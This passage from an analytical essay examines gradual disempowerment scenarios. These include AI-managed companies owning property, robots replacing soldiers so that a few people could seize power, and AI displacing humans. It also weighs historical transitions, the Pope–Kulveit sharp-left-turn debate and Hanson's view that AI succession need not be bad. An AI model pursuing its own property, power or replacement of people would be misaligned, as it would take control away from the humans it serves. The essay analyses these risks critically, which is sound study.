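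- *AI systems control property of their own.* Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. They cite the writer Scott Alexander's idea of automated companies that form self-sufficient parts of the economy. The law might not even have to recognise AI as a person. Companies can already own property and, in the United States, pay for political campaigns, so a company with only AI managers could do the same.
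- *Nobody enforces the owners' rights.* Ownership depends on courts and police. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse. If robots replaced the soldiers, a few people with the right passwords could seize everything, including other people's AI.

Wiblin suggested that permanently denying legal rights to beings more numerous, intelligent and persuasive than people would be unstable, and Duvenaud agreed. They may be right, but the historical support for this is limited. Some societies denied rights to most of their members for centuries, even though those people badly wanted them. Developers might be able to build AI systems that don't want property at all.

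Narayanan would rather stop the process much earlier. He said in Seoul that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was "aligned". He thinks preventing that future will take laws and politics. Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on what AI can own, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the greater the reward for getting around it, and the rule may fail if other countries don't adopt it.

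Their main disagreement is therefore about whether such rules can survive competition. Duvenaud's comparison with 12-year-olds slightly favours Narayanan, because many countries have kept children out of factories for generations even though some employers would have liked the cheap labour. But adults usually do the work better, so those laws cost the economy little. A ban on AI managers that were far better than human ones would cost much more, so it would be harder to keep.

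### How much can a few transitions show?

The economist Robin Hanson is much more willing to extrapolate. In *Robin Hanson*, an Info-Tech Research Group interview, he said that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. He considers it a fairly robust prediction that more capable newcomers will again come to dominate.

These three transitions are weak evidence, because the probability they imply depends mostly on how one classifies two of them. Laplace's rule, which assumes no other knowledge, estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Three replacements in three transitions give 4/5, or 80%. But most industrial workers were the children or grandchildren of farmers, so people changed their way of life without being replaced. If industrialisation doesn't count, the estimate falls to 60%. Farming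 is a mixed case, since farmers replaced most foragers in Britain, but foragers in the Near East took up farming themselves. If it doesn't count either, the estimate is 40%. The rule also assumes that AI is another trial of the same kind.

Kulveit and Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued about whether it is the same kind. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope considered the claim that AI will suddenly leap ahead because humans once did. He thinks humans did so for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

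An animal learns all its life, but it passes on its genes and almost none of what it has learned. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genes once. Culture removed this enormous bottleneck by letting people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, human knowledge could then improve about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

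AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale, so Pope sees no similar bottleneck for AI to overcome. He concludes that human evolution shouldn't be used in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but expects the jump to be smaller than the one culture gave humans.

Kulveit replied that nobody understands the human leap well enough to be so sure. Animals had ways to pass on what they learned long before humans existed. Young animals copy their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which should make copying easier. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do more of it sooner. Kulveit thinks that culture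 may instead have started a second evolutionary search, among ideas rather than genes, which led to fire, language and trade. Such a search might also produce sudden jumps in AI.

He also doubted that AI learns efficiently. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the explanation didn't carry over to the next conversation. This seems similar to the bottleneck that Pope says AI doesn't have. Companies have since let some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but these are a poor substitute for learning.

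Kulveit seems right that the cause of the human leap is too uncertain to rule out a parallel with AI. But that uncertainty is an equally good reason not to use the leap as evidence, and he shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution. Kulveit and Pope were also arguing about sudden jumps, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require.

Pope's test, that a past event is a guide to AI only if the same cause is at work, is still useful for the other precedents. Farmers displaced foragers largely because a hectare of crops fed more people, who then needed more land. Part of this could apply to AI, since more computers can run more AI systems, which then need more electricity and space. But companies build data centres because they expect somebody to pay for them, whereas farmers had children whether or not anyone wanted more farmers. The parallel is close only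 if AI systems can pay for their own expansion, or if the people who pay for it don't care whom it displaces.

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% (doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values). The figure reflects his judgement about incentives, and no count of past transitions could justify one so precise. Someone who trusts laws and voters more could accept the same history and give a much lower figure.

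### Would it be a loss if AI took over?

Hanson expects AI to replace people but doesn't think this has to be bad. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants. Our distant ancestors would probably have disliked much of how we live, and he sees no reason to insist that the future share his values. He wants the future to be large and capable, and full of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as people always have. He thinks those who belong to the old way of life should join the new one as best they can.

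Hanson worries more about culture. As Duvenaud explained his view, groups with harmful customs once tended to lose out to others. For example, the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, no longer exist. Now that most people are richer and share one global culture, this check is weaker, so on this view culture may drift in directions that harm people even without AI.

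Hanson's position depends heavily on what the descendants are like. His book *The Age of Em* describes computer copies of individual human brains, which would presumably have feelings much like ours. It is far less clear that a descendant of today's chatbots would feel anything. Kulveit and colleagues mention what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", a rich and busy civilisation without any conscious beings. Such a future would fail Hanson's test, because nobody in it would find life meaningful.

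The comparison with children also makes the transition look too benign. Parents usually raise their children, shape their values and die before them of causes unrelated to them. The Tasmanians had no such relationship with the colonists. Even if AI systems turned out to be happy and wise, people alive at the time could still lose their homes or starve, and their successors' flourishing would be little comfort to them. Hanson would presumably not want this either, since he hopes that people can join the new world. Whether they could join it depends on whether they would be useful there or, if not, whether anyone would be willing to support them.
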